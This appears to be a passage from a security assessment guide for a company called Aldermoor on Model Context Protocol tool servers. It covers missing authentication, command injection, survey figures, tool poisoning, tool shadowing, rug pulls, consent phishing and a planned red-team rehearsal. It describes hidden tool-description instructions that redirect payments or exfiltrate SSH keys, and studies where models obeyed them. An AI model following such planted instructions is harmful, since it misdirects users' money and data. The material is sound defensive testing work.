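Problems also arise when a server passes tokens on to other services. A token should name its audience, the service it was issued for, and each service should reject tokens meant for another. Suppose the contract server accepts any valid Aldermoor token and forwards it to the archive. A token stolen from the canteen's booking system might then open the archive, whose logs would show the employee and not the tool server that made the request. A tester can send the contract server a valid token for an unrelated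 service and see whether the server refuses it. The tester also checks that the token reaching the archive differs from the one the client sent.

Many servers use API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, attributes this to services that don't support OAuth, the standard by which a user grants an application a limited, short-lived token. The user instead gives the server an API key, typically through a configuration file that the host manages. Trail of Bits saw this in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab.

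The security company Astrix found that 79% of API keys reached their servers through environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This is normal practice and safer than writing the key into the code. But the key is often loaded from a plain text file that ends up in a backup or a shared code repository. Other programs running under the same user may also be able to read the key. A tester searches configuration files, repositories and logs for keys. Aldermoor can also leave a canary key in one of these places, so any use of it raises an alarm.

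A server that serves several customers has to keep their data apart on every call, including data it stores temporarily for speed. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Huang and others, who found that tool servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation without checking who is making the next call, so a second customer inherits the access granted to the first. Pico (2026) dates a cross-customer exposure at Asana, which makes project-management software, to June 2025, but the entry is one line in a timeline and is poor evidence about which check failed. A tester can check for this problem by setting up two customer accounts, putting a marked record in each, and making calls from both, first in quick succession and then at the same moment. Aldermoor can ask the outside developer of the currency server for test results.

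### Input that turns into a command, a path or a request

Many tools pass their input to another program. A file converter, for instance, may insert a file name into a line of text and pass that line to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. If the file name contains characters with a special meaning in the shell, the shell runs part of the name as a command. The same mistake allows SQL injection, and the remedy is much the same.

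The model writes tool calls after reading outside text, so wording from a supplier's email can end up in a call. Requiring a login doesn't stop that call, because it comes from the legitimate host. Developers of tool servers have an extra reason to overlook the problem, because the input seems to come from their own model.

*CVE-2025-35028* (2025), an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in a server called HexStrike AI that scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity. By default, the server ran the arguments it received as part of a command without trying to clean them first. The command ran with the server's privileges, typically those of root, the account that can do anything on the machine.

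Attackers can exploit file paths in a similar way. If a tool is meant to open files in only one folder, an attacker can give it a path that leads outside that folder, and the tool may open the file there. According to Endor Labs, a software security company, researchers publicised three flaws in January 2026 in Anthropic's server for Git, the system in which programmers store successive versions of their code. One problem, according to CloudTweaks' *MCP Security* (2026), was that the server never checked the boundary an operator had configured for file paths. Reviewing the configuration would not have revealed this flaw, because the configuration itself was correct. A tester therefore has to request a marked file outside the boundary to see whether the server opens it.

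Tools that fetch web pages raise a related problem, called server-side request forgery. The caller supplies an address, and the server fetches it from inside the network, where it can reach systems that outsiders cannot. On a rented cloud machine, one such internal address may hand out temporary credentials to any program that requests them. Padilla flagged 29 of 414 live servers for this fault. In one confirmed case, the server took 11.9 seconds to respond to a request for the credential service's address, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. The delay is decent evidence that the server tried to reach the address, but it doesn't show that the server received any credentials.

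Unchecked input can also come from the server. The connector mcp-remote lets a host built for local servers use remote ones. During sign-in, it accepted a web address from the remote server and passed it to the operating system without adequate checks, so a hostile server could run commands on the user's machine. VentureBeat reports that the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 and that the package has been downloaded more than 500,000 times. Inspecting only the tool servers misses this kind of flaw, so the inventory should also list the connectors on the clerk's machine and their versions.

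To test for any of these faults, a tester works on a copy of the server and uses inputs that leave a harmless trace. An input might create an empty marked file if a shell runs it, or make the server contact a web server that the tester controls. The trace proves that the input got through, so the tester does not need to read real data.

### The dispute over locally launched servers

To start a stdio server, the host runs a command from its configuration. In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that this arrangement is itself a vulnerability. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* says that Anthropic's software kits pass the configured command to the operating system without checking that it starts a tool server.

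The researchers had begun with GPT Researcher, an application that lets users configure their own tool servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any command entered in that configuration ran on the application's server, even if no tool server started and the user got an error message. The researchers traced the behaviour through LangChain, a popular kit for building agents, to Anthropic's code. LangChain and Anthropic both said the behaviour was expected.

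Anthropic told OX Security that the change to the configuration file needs the user's explicit permission, so it did not consider the behaviour a valid vulnerability. It updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters and said that developers are responsible for securing the code. The researchers answered that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to discover the danger. They wanted Anthropic to limit which commands its kits will run, which would protect every application built on them.

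ARMO, another security vendor, accepts the finding but disputes that it is new. Code editors, build tools and package managers have run commands from configuration files for years. Someone who can write to those files on a developer's machine hardly needs MCP to run commands there.

The disagreement is mostly about who can write the launch command. If only the machine's owner can, Anthropic's answer is reasonable, because the owner could run the command anyway. It fails for a web application that lets strangers fill in the command, because they don't own the machine it runs on. OX Security's list of vulnerabilities includes several such products, some of which did not even require a login. Anthropic's answer is also a poor fit for Windsurf, a code editor where, the researchers say, injected text led to command execution without any action by the user. The other editors they called vulnerable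 all required some user interaction.

A safer default in the kits would probably have prevented some of these cases, but the proposed fix is weaker than it sounds. OX Security's own list includes Upsonic, a product that already allowed only approved commands. The researchers got around this restriction through the arguments of an approved program that downloads and runs other programs.

The claims about scale also need care, because "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances is an upper estimate. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms. Their table has ten rows but repeats one CVE number, and it marks three of the ten products as patched. The result is still serious. Testers can look for every form, file and program that can change a launch command, and check whether anyone other than the machine's administrator can use it.

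### What the surveys counted

To estimate how common these faults are, researchers have examined live servers, source code, directory entries and CVE records, so their percentages are hard to compare. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) sampled two public directories of servers. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports Astrix's study of open-source code. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, an article by a security vendor, summarises work on CVEs from 2025 by Arve Kjoelen, a former head of security at McAfee.

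| Study | Sample | Method | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Contacted candidates from two search engines for internet-connected devices | Published May 2026 | 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used fixed tokens or keys, 30.45% used OAuth |
| Skverer | More than 5,200 open-source servers | Studied how the software handles credentials | October 2025 | 88% need credentials, 53% rely on long-lived secrets, 8.5% use OAuth |
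| Padilla | 640 live servers, 414 of them tested | Contacted candidates from eleven sources, then ran live tests | July 2026 | 380 of the 414 lacked OAuth |
| Sohail | 179 directory entries, 76 reachable | Connected, then scanned the tool descriptions where possible | Published September 2026 | 63 required a login, 7 were open, 6 failed to connect |
| Kjoelen | 99 MCP-related CVEs | Sorted them by type of flaw | CVEs from 2025 | About 60% were command injection |

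Zhou and colleagues provide the best figure for missing authentication, at 40.55% of servers. They began with 28,715 candidates, kept those that answered like an MCP server, and checked 100 of these by hand, finding one false match. They also looked at a random selection of the unauthenticated servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the figure doesn't measure how many valuable systems are left open.

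Padilla's figure of 91.8% without OAuth may overstate how many servers are open to anyone, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. In the one scan that distinguished the two cases, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let a caller use tools without any credential. Padilla also excluded servers that returned an authentication error on first contact, which removed many of the better-protected ones before testing began.

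In Sohail's small sample, by contrast, only 7 of 76 reachable servers were open. Of the 76, 56 came from Smithery, a directory that also hosts servers and puts its own login in front of them. Of those 56, 53 required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 from the official registry. The choice of host may thus matter more than the developer's diligence, although careful developers may also prefer such hosts. However, the study cites a 2026 version of its scanner despite dating its measurements to June 2025, and a few of its references look like placeholders.

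Skverer's figures describe downloadable software. They don't show how many copies are in use or whether operators require a login. The 60% for command injection is a share of reported flaws. Researchers can demonstrate command injection clearly and get a CVE for it, but an operator's failure to turn on a login usually doesn't get one.

None of the live surveys reached servers inside company networks, where Aldermoor's contract server sits. The surveys' percentages can justify testing that server but can't replace the test.

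### What a scan can show about exploitability

A scan can show that a server answers without a login, runs a version with a known flaw, or uses risky functions in its code. It is harder to tell whether an attacker can exploit any of these. Endor Labs found that 82% of 2,614 MCP implementations use file operations prone to path faults and 34% use functions associated with command injection. A file tool has to open files, so the 82% reflects what tool servers do more than how many are vulnerable.

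The estimates drop as the tests get closer to a real attack. Padilla flagged 38 of 414 live servers for command injection, about 9%. The scanner's counts for all fault types except authentication add up to 275, with some servers counted several times, while 68 vulnerabilities went forward for disclosure. In *Hunt Them All*, written for Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 open-source repositories and judged 4.1% of the flaws it identified to be exploitable. That figure is a share of suspected flaws, not of servers, and it suggests that an unreviewed scan report will contain many false alarms.

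A clean scan can also mislead. All seven open servers in Sohail's study passed a scan for poisoned tool descriptions, but the scanner could not inspect the other 63 because they required a login. Sohail describes this as a trade-off, since a login requirement blocks strangers, including anyone who wants to inspect the tools before connecting to them. Aldermoor can avoid this problem on its own servers by giving the tester an account. For an outside server, it may have to ask the operator for access or for a signed list of tools.

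Scans also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 did not respond three days later. Some may have been only temporarily down, but a company that scans once a year will probably miss a server that a developer puts up for a weekend.

Some damaging failures involve no flaw that a scanner would recognise. For example, tests for injection won't detect a service account with overly broad permissions. According to the vendor's article on Kjoelen's work, many of the largest MCP-related incidents, including ones involving GitHub and Supabase, occurred in systems that worked as designed.

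### How the authorisation rules changed

MCP had no login requirement at first and then adopted OAuth in stages, which helps explain the state of existing servers. In an OAuth login, the client first identifies itself to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The user then approves the request on a sign-in page in their browser. The server sends a one-time code to a return address that belongs to the client, and the client exchanges the code for a token. An extra step called PKCE ties the exchange to the client that began it, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.

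Zhou and colleagues trace the rules up to November 2025. The July 2026 entry is based on the maintainers' description of the release candidate, a near-final draft that brings the Model Context Protocol closer to how companies already use OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related sign-in standard.

| Revision | Rules for remote servers |
| --- | --- |
| November 2024 | No mandatory authentication |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the framework for logins over the web. Clients must use PKCE and should be able to register themselves automatically |
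| June 2025 | Clients get a standard way to find the right authorisation server. Servers must check that a token was meant for them |
| November 2025 | Clients preferably identify themselves through a document at a web address. Automatic registration remains mainly for older software |
| July 2026 | Authorisation follows ordinary OAuth and OpenID Connect practice more closely |

Researchers disagree on whether the June 2025 revision of the specification requires OAuth. Sohail reads it as requiring OAuth for every hosted server, while Padilla describes it as optional. Padilla's reading fits the servers people actually run. The two readings can be partly reconciled, because the specification sets out how a server should handle authorisation if it has any, but lets a server go without it.

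The latest version of MCP was released on 28 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes its authorisation as hardened. *MCP 2026-07-28*, by the Italian software firm noze, identifies three changes that tighten it. Because this version has no sessions, a server that used to check the caller only when a session opened must now check every request, and a hasty migration could remove the check altogether. Developers who started early also need to check their work against the final text, as Jaiswal's migration guide, *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), warned when it came out a week before the release.

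Older servers lag for several reasons. The protocol went through five versions in twenty months, and the first did not require a login. Servers written for that version still work for their users, so nobody is pressing the developers to change them. Replacing an API key with OAuth also takes work, including setting up an authorisation server, and the service behind the tool may not support OAuth. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers implement just enough for clients to connect and leave out the security checks.

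Their tests of servers that do use OAuth support this. All 119 had at least one flaw, with 325 flaws in total. On 114 servers, anyone could anonymously register a client with any return address. An attacker could register their own address, send a victim a link to the genuine sign-in page and receive the authorization code once the victim approved. On 81 servers, a client could leave out PKCE or use a weaker form of it. The finding that every server was flawed probably overstates how bad OAuth servers are in general, because the researchers could only test those that let outsiders register and complete a login. They excluded 316 others because of strict company access controls.

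So a tester at Aldermoor needs to know not only that the contract server uses OAuth, but also which revision the server follows, who can register a client, and whether the server rejects a token issued for something else.

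## How can a malicious tool take over an agent?

In the second scenario on Aldermoor's scope sheet, the attacker is the outside developer who runs the currency server, so requiring a login doesn't help. The developer can write text that the model reads before every task, because the host puts the currency tool's description into the same context as those of the mail, contract and payments tools. This gives the developer a way to start an attack even though the currency tool only converts prices and holds none of Aldermoor's credentials.

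### Why the agent need not call the tool

Suppose the developer adds a sentence to the currency tool's description that gives a false new bank account number for a valve supplier. The clerk then asks the agent to pay that supplier's invoice, which is already in euros. The agent has no reason to call the currency tool, but the false number is in its context, and it may use that number when it calls the payments tool. The payments server receives a well-formed request from the usual host under the usual service account. The currency server's log contains only the host's request for a list of tools.

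The attack works through the agent's other tools. If the agent had only a currency converter, the same sentence could at most lead to a false answer. If it also has a payments tool, it can become a confused deputy, using its own access to prepare payments for the converter's developer, who has no right to prepare them.

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The company's researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a popular programming agent. The tool's description contained a hidden instruction to read private files and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the user's SSH keys, which open remote machines, and a configuration file that may hold credentials for other servers. It then sent both to the malicious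 server. Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but the dialog didn't show the full input, even when expanded.

In that experiment, the agent still called the malicious tool. In another, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and to a malicious one with a similar tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a rule about the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient, and the change appeared only in the inputs of the call. Invariant Labs calls this "tool shadowing". The company, which develops security products for agents, gave no success rates for either demonstration, but later studies have produced similar effects in many models.

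### Six attacks and the reviews that might catch them

**Tool poisoning** requires control of one connected tool's description or schema. A reviewer can catch it by reading the full text that reaches the model. Many hosts show only the tool's name or a shortened description in the user interface, so checking there isn't enough.

**Tool shadowing** is tool poisoning that targets another server's tool. The attacker needs the same control as in tool poisoning, plus a trusted tool worth misusing. The user sees only calls to that trusted tool. Reviewers should read all the tool descriptions together, because a passage about supplier accounts in a currency tool's description looks odd only to someone who knows that the agent also has a payments tool.

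**Look-alike names** can fool the person who installs a tool or the agent that chooses between two installed tools. The attacker publishes a package, or offers a tool, under a familiar name. The framework, the software kit developers use to build an agent, determines what happens when two tools share a name. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested twelve frameworks and found that one, Pydantic AI, refuses to register a tool whose name is already in use. A familiar name doesn't show who published a tool, so a reviewer should check the publisher through the real company's website.

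**Persuasive tool descriptions** can lead an agent to choose a malicious tool over an honest one. For example, an attacker can claim that a malicious converter is faster and more accurate. One of Invariant's researchers, writing as lbeurerkellner (2025), notes that descriptions influence the model's choice of tool as well as its behaviour, and the six agencies warned of the same thing. A reviewer who looks for suspicious instructions will find none, and honest developers praise their tools too. It is more useful to run the same tasks with and without the new tool and compare which tools the agent picks.

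**Harmful results** reach the agent after it calls the tool. A currency server, for example, could return a correct price followed by an instruction, or just a wrong price. The attacker must control the server's responses or a source the server uses, such as a web page. Reviewers can't detect this attack by reading the tool's description, and a server can return harmless results until the review ends, so someone has to log and check the results while the agent is in use.

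A tester can't assume that attack text which works in a tool's result will also work in its description. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took attack texts from InjecAgent, a test set for injected tool results, and moved them into descriptions. The moved texts succeeded 0.1% of the time against a small Qwen3 model in its reasoning mode, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. The researchers suggest that a result gets more weight because it is the most recent text in the context. A description is one of many, so the model also needs to know when the instruction applies. If Aldermoor's red team pasted a successful email injection into the currency tool's description and it failed, they would learn very little about whether other text in that description could work.

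In a **rug pull**, the attacker changes the description, code or answers of a tool that the victim has already approved, and the user usually sees nothing. In all twelve frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, the agent requests the tool list at most once per session, so a new description would take effect in the next session. Invariant Labs points out that a rug pull combined with shadowing can hijack an agent without the malicious tool appearing in the log the user sees. To catch a rug pull, a reviewer has to compare the current tool with the approved one.

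| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the user sees | Most useful review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool poisoning | One tool's description or schema | A summary, or just a name | Read the full text sent to the model |
| Tool shadowing | The same, beside a useful trusted tool | Calls to the trusted tool | Read all descriptions together |
| Look-alike name | A package or tool with a familiar name | The expected name | Verify the publisher |
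| Description written to win | A tool offered beside its rivals | A plausible choice | Compare choices with and without it |
| Harmful result | The server's answers or their source | The agent's summary | Log and check results in use |
| Rug pull | An update to an approved tool | Usually nothing | Compare with the approved version |

### From demonstration to real attacks

Less than six months after Invariant's disclosure, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, which sends email for other companies' applications, keeps the code of its official tool server on GitHub. Somebody copied this code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of software packages. Postmark says it had not published its server on npm before the incident, so a developer who searched there for the official package would have found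 only the fake.

Koi counts fifteen versions of the package that worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms the version and the method. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed.

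The case combined a look-alike name with a rug pull, but it wasn't tool poisoning. The leak happened in the tool's code when the agent called it to send an email, so even a model that never obeyed hidden instructions would have leaked every message. The tool's description hadn't changed, so comparing the old and new versions of it would have revealed nothing wrong, but the extra recipient would have appeared in the company's mail logs.

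The number of people the package harmed is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that the package affected about 300 organisations and stole 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, an email security vendor, reports 1,643 downloads in total. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, two days before the malicious version. The download figures are compatible if the package was online for a little over a week. But Koi also says teams had relied on the tool for months, which doesn't fit these dates, and its estimate of 300 organisations is probably too high.

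Attackers have published malicious tools on a larger scale in the OpenClaw marketplace, where plugins are called skills. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi examined 2,857 skills and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. Microsoft cites a similar count of 336. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, mentions a higher estimate by Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks. The samples differ, and both percentages are based on the skills uploaded, not on how many people installed them.

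Of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, 335 used fake prerequisites to trick the user, rather than the model, into installing a program that steals data from Apple computers. Unit 42 explains that a skill can also do damage once it is installed, because OpenClaw doesn't separate the skill from the agent's authority. The skill can therefore act through accounts where the agent is already logged in, without exploiting a conventional software flaw.

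Neither case shows that criminals commonly poison tool descriptions. The documented harm came from changed code and fake installation steps, which are older methods applied to a new kind of package. Aldermoor should therefore examine a tool's code and publisher as carefully as its description.

### What three studies counted

Researchers have measured tool poisoning mostly in laboratories. Wang and colleagues built MCPTox from 45 real tool servers with 353 tools. They invented poisoned tools for each server and paired them with ordinary user requests to make 1,348 test cases. In each case, they put the poisoned description into the model's context beside the server's real tools, submitted the request and recorded the call the model wrote. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instruction. They did not check whether the call would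 have caused harm.

Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest, at 72.8%. The most effective attacks changed an input in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the agent take an extra action before an ordinary task succeeded 26.7% of the time. Aldermoor's false account number resembles the first kind, since the clerk wants a payment and only one field is wrong.

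The models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the hidden instruction. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers counted these cases as failures because they were less stealthy, but a real attacker might be satisfied with that outcome.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for each of four Qwen3 models by 22 to 35 percentage points, which supports their conclusion. The evidence on model size is weaker, because with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

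*Automatic Red Teaming LLM-based Agents with Model Context Protocol Tools* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoMalTool, a system that generates malicious tools automatically. It takes a benign tool package and rewrites a description so that the agent either supplies wrong inputs or misreads the result. The tool's code still works as before. One model writes the description, another judges whether a scanner would flag it, and a simulated agent tries it out. If either check fails, the system revises the description, up to ten times. A malicious tool cost about $0.03 and took around 200 seconds to produce.

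The researchers applied this to 53 tools for share trading, WhatsApp messages and files. About 85% of attempts produced a malicious tool that passed both checks. They then tested a sample of these in real agent products, leaving out tasks that the agent couldn't complete even with the benign tool. In the preprint, which covered Claude Desktop and Cline, 35.3% of the attacks worked. For the journal version, accepted in May 2026, He and colleagues added Cursor and Windsurf and report 34.2%. The sample included only tools that had already succeeded in simulation, so the success rate across all attempts would be lower.

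Agents were again easier to trick into supplying wrong inputs than into misreading results. In a table by He and colleagues, attacks that supplied wrong inputs to the WhatsApp tools worked 66.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.1 and 41.6% against the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. This contradicts their description of Opus 4.1 as the most robust model on every server. Each agent was connected to a single server, so the results don't cover shadowing between servers. They also left out attacks on the agent's choice of tool.

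Shaikh and Montaruli, who will present their study at a workshop in November 2026, ran the tools and checked where the data went. They tested 9,720 combinations of 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. Each agent had access to a legitimate server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a marked secret. The attack usually tried to send the secret to a canary web server, which logged every request. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the canary received a request, or if the agent made a call that read the marked file or contained the secret or the canary's address.

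By this measure, 2,113 attacks succeeded, or 22.9% of those with a clear result. The secret verifiably reached the canary in 255 of them. In another 487, the agent contacted the canary without delivering the secret, and in the remaining 1,371 the only evidence was a tool call. The attacks in which the secret didn't verifiably arrive could still have been harmful outside the test. In 1,067 cases, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that was designed to record the call and return a dummy answer without contacting the canary, so the secret couldn't have arrived.

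The choice of model affected attack success far more than the choice of framework. Success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the twelve frameworks fell between 23% and 26%. None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, largely because it rejected duplicate names before the model saw them. AG2 had the lowest, 4.6%, because its software rarely completed the outgoing call, although the model still requested it.

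| Study | Models | Test | What counted as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,348 cases on 45 real servers' tool lists | The model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that served the attack | 36.5% on average, 72.8% at most |
| He and colleagues | Include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | Automatically written tools in four agent products | The agent showed the intended bad behaviour | 34.2% on average |
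| Shaikh and Montaruli | Include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 9,720 combinations, run 22–24 July 2026 | The agent made an attack call or contacted the canary | 22.9% overall, 49.7% for the weakest model |

The studies used different attacks and counted different outcomes, so the falling percentages don't show that agents in general became safer. The 72.8% figure is also a maximum, whereas 22.9% is an average. Results depend heavily on the method, even for the same model. MCPTox puts DeepSeek-R1's vulnerability at 70.9%, while Shaikh and Montaruli put it at 3.6%. Differences in the poisoned texts may explain part of the gap. The model may also have often failed to use tools properly in the later test, and a model that can't complete a task looks safe on this measure. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model finished its tasks without an attack.

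Their study provides better evidence of progress because every model faced the same scenarios. Attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against three newer Claude models, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 12.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.8 also refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description, so the near absence of refusals in MCPTox no longer holds for every model. But newer models aren't always safer, and the rate for Mistral Large rose from 21.6% to 43.7% between versions 2 and 3. The scenarios also used published techniques that some models may have seen in training, and nobody adapted them to the models that resisted. In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model correctly identified the attack as a prompt injection but still carried it out.

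None of the studies covers models released after July 2026. Aldermoor can use the studies to decide what to test, but it will have to measure its own agent.

### Rehearsing the attack with a harmless tool

A red team can imitate the currency server without involving its developer. The team writes a working price converter and puts it in a private registry, a package catalogue that only the isolated copy of Aldermoor's agent can reach. It shouldn't use a public registry, because strangers or their automated builds might install the tool. The tool reads no files and makes no connections outside the test. The only account number in its poisoned description belongs to Aldermoor.

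The rehearsal then goes through these stages:

1. **Approval.** The team submits a clean version through Aldermoor's normal process and records who looks at the publisher, the code and the description.
2. **Baseline.** The agent does ordinary purchasing tasks with the clean version. This shows how often it finishes them and what it normally stores in memory, which Shaikh and Montaruli's results lack.
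3. **Rug pull.** The team publishes an update that changes only the description. It now claims that the canary account belongs to a supplier.
4. **Attack sessions.** The team runs the twenty sessions in the scope. Some tasks need a currency conversion and some don't, so the team can see whether the agent has to call the tool.
5. **Follow-up.** In a later session, somebody asks the agent to pay the supplier, and the team checks the memory and the proposed transfer.
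6. **Removal.** The team withdraws the tool, restores the memory and confirms that the false account number no longer appears in the agent's context.

The team can reuse the same tool to test other attacks, changing one thing at a time. It can give the tool the name of an existing one, write a description that praises the tool more than an honest competitor's does, or move the false claim from the tool's description to its results. If the team made all these changes at once, it wouldn't know which one had fooled the agent.

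The rehearsal also tests Aldermoor's staff. If the host raises an alert at the third stage and the IT department approves the update without reading it, the team should report the approval, even if the model ignores the false account number in all twenty sessions.

### What the remedies miss

An approved list limits the agent to named servers. It keeps out unknown tools, including look-alikes and overpraised rivals, if the reviewer identified the right publisher. A developer who mistook postmark-mcp for the official package would have put the fake on the list, so the list should record each tool's source and version as well as its name. The list offers no protection if an approved server later turns malicious or returns harmful results.

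Pinning, which Invariant Labs recommended in its first disclosure, keeps Aldermoor on the version it has reviewed. Users who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have avoided the backdoor, but anyone who first installed 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious version. Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review and release updates promptly.

Pinning is weaker for a remote server like the currency tool, because the developer can change the code without Aldermoor installing anything. Aldermoor can still store a hash of the description and schema, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, and check at each connection that it still matches. This check detects a changed description, but not changed code behind the same description.

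Signing a tool's description lets the host check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend signing but didn't test it. A signature can expose an impostor if the host already knows the real publisher's key. It doesn't show that the publisher is honest. The developer of postmark-mcp, for example, could have signed every version with his own key.

An alert that a tool has changed is only useful if the host checks for changes itself, since a malicious server needn't announce them. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported this problem to the maintainers of the MCP software kit, the maintainers replied that hosts should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls, not by relying on a notification that the attacker controls. They are right about the notification, but their alternative is less convincing when the host hides a call's inputs, as Cursor did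 in Invariant's experiment. Even a reliable alert misses a tool that was malicious from the start, and staff who see frequent alerts about harmless updates may start dismissing them without reading.

Scanners search tool descriptions for suspicious text. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple one that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 benign descriptions. Six of these merely referred to another tool from the same server, which is often helpful. The scanner missed attacks that were phrased as company policy, written in another language or delivered in tool results.

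AutoMalTool's descriptions were harder to detect, as expected from a system that revises its text to avoid detection. He et al. tested them against MCP-Scan, from Invariant Labs, and the core detection module of A.I.G, from Tencent. Their summary gives detection rates of 11.1% for MCP-Scan and 23.4% for A.I.G, but these figures match only one server and one type of attack. Across all the combinations of server and attack type in the preprint, MCP-Scan detected between 2.5% and 13.3% of the malicious tools, and A.I.G between 7.5% and 23.4%. A.I.G may have done better because it reads the package's code as well as the description.

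Scanning for changes in behaviour may work better for cases like postmark-mcp. Koi says its product flagged version 1.0.16 for a change in behaviour. The company has an interest in saying so, though, and one success doesn't show how many malicious updates such a product misses.

Framework developers mostly regard these checks as someone else's job. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft answered that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its AutoGen framework documents servers as trusted. Deepset, which develops the Haystack framework, expects users to vet outside servers. This is partly reasonable, because a general-purpose library can't determine whether a currency tool has a good reason to mention supplier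 accounts.

Aldermoor does know, so it should do the vetting itself. It may also decide that the currency tool isn't worth the trouble, since the clerk can look up an exchange rate.

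## How are people tricked into authorising harmful actions?

A fraudster who can only email Aldermoor still needs the clerk to approve the transfer. But the agent fills in the approval prompt after reading the fraudster's email, so the clerk can't spot a wrong account number without another record of the supplier's bank details.

Human approval was the weakness Microsoft's red team exploited most consistently. The team got past it by tiring people out with requests, influencing whether the agent asked for approval at all, and reaching harmful outcomes through steps that didn't seem to need a review. In several engagements, nobody had to click anything after starting the agent, so a better approval prompt would not have helped. The finding is a good reason to test approval, but Microsoft gives no rates, so it doesn't show how often a clerk would approve a false payment.

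### Three kinds of authorisation

An attacker may want a person to install or connect a tool, give an application access to an account, or approve a single action. The person sees something different in each case, and the authorisation lasts for a different length of time.

| Decision | What the person sees | What the person authorises | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installing or connecting a tool | A name, a description and perhaps a download count | Code that runs with the user's or agent's access, and text that enters the model's context | Until somebody removes the tool, often including its updates |
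| Granting an account permission | A sign-in page and a list of permissions | A token that lets the application read or send mail, for example | Until the grant expires or somebody withdraws it |
| Approving one action | A command, or a few fields and a reason | Everything that the call sets off | Once, unless the person chooses "always allow" |

The malicious OpenClaw skills used fake prerequisites to deceive people at the first decision, whether to install a tool. Users couldn't detect the deception by reading the installation instructions, because the attacker had written them. Even an accurate description covers only the current version of a tool, so developers who let postmark-mcp update automatically had in effect also authorised the later version that copied their email.

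### Consent phishing through a genuine Microsoft page

In consent phishing, an attacker tricks someone into granting an application access to their account through OAuth. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password, because the victim signs in on the provider's real page. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) demonstrates a version that uses Microsoft Copilot Studio, a service where customers build and host their own agents.

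The victim receives a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The page looks much like Microsoft's own Copilot and has a login button, which leads to a request to grant permissions to the attacker's application. If the victim accepts, a page at another Microsoft address shows a numeric code, which the victim types into the chat. The agent then answers questions as usual.

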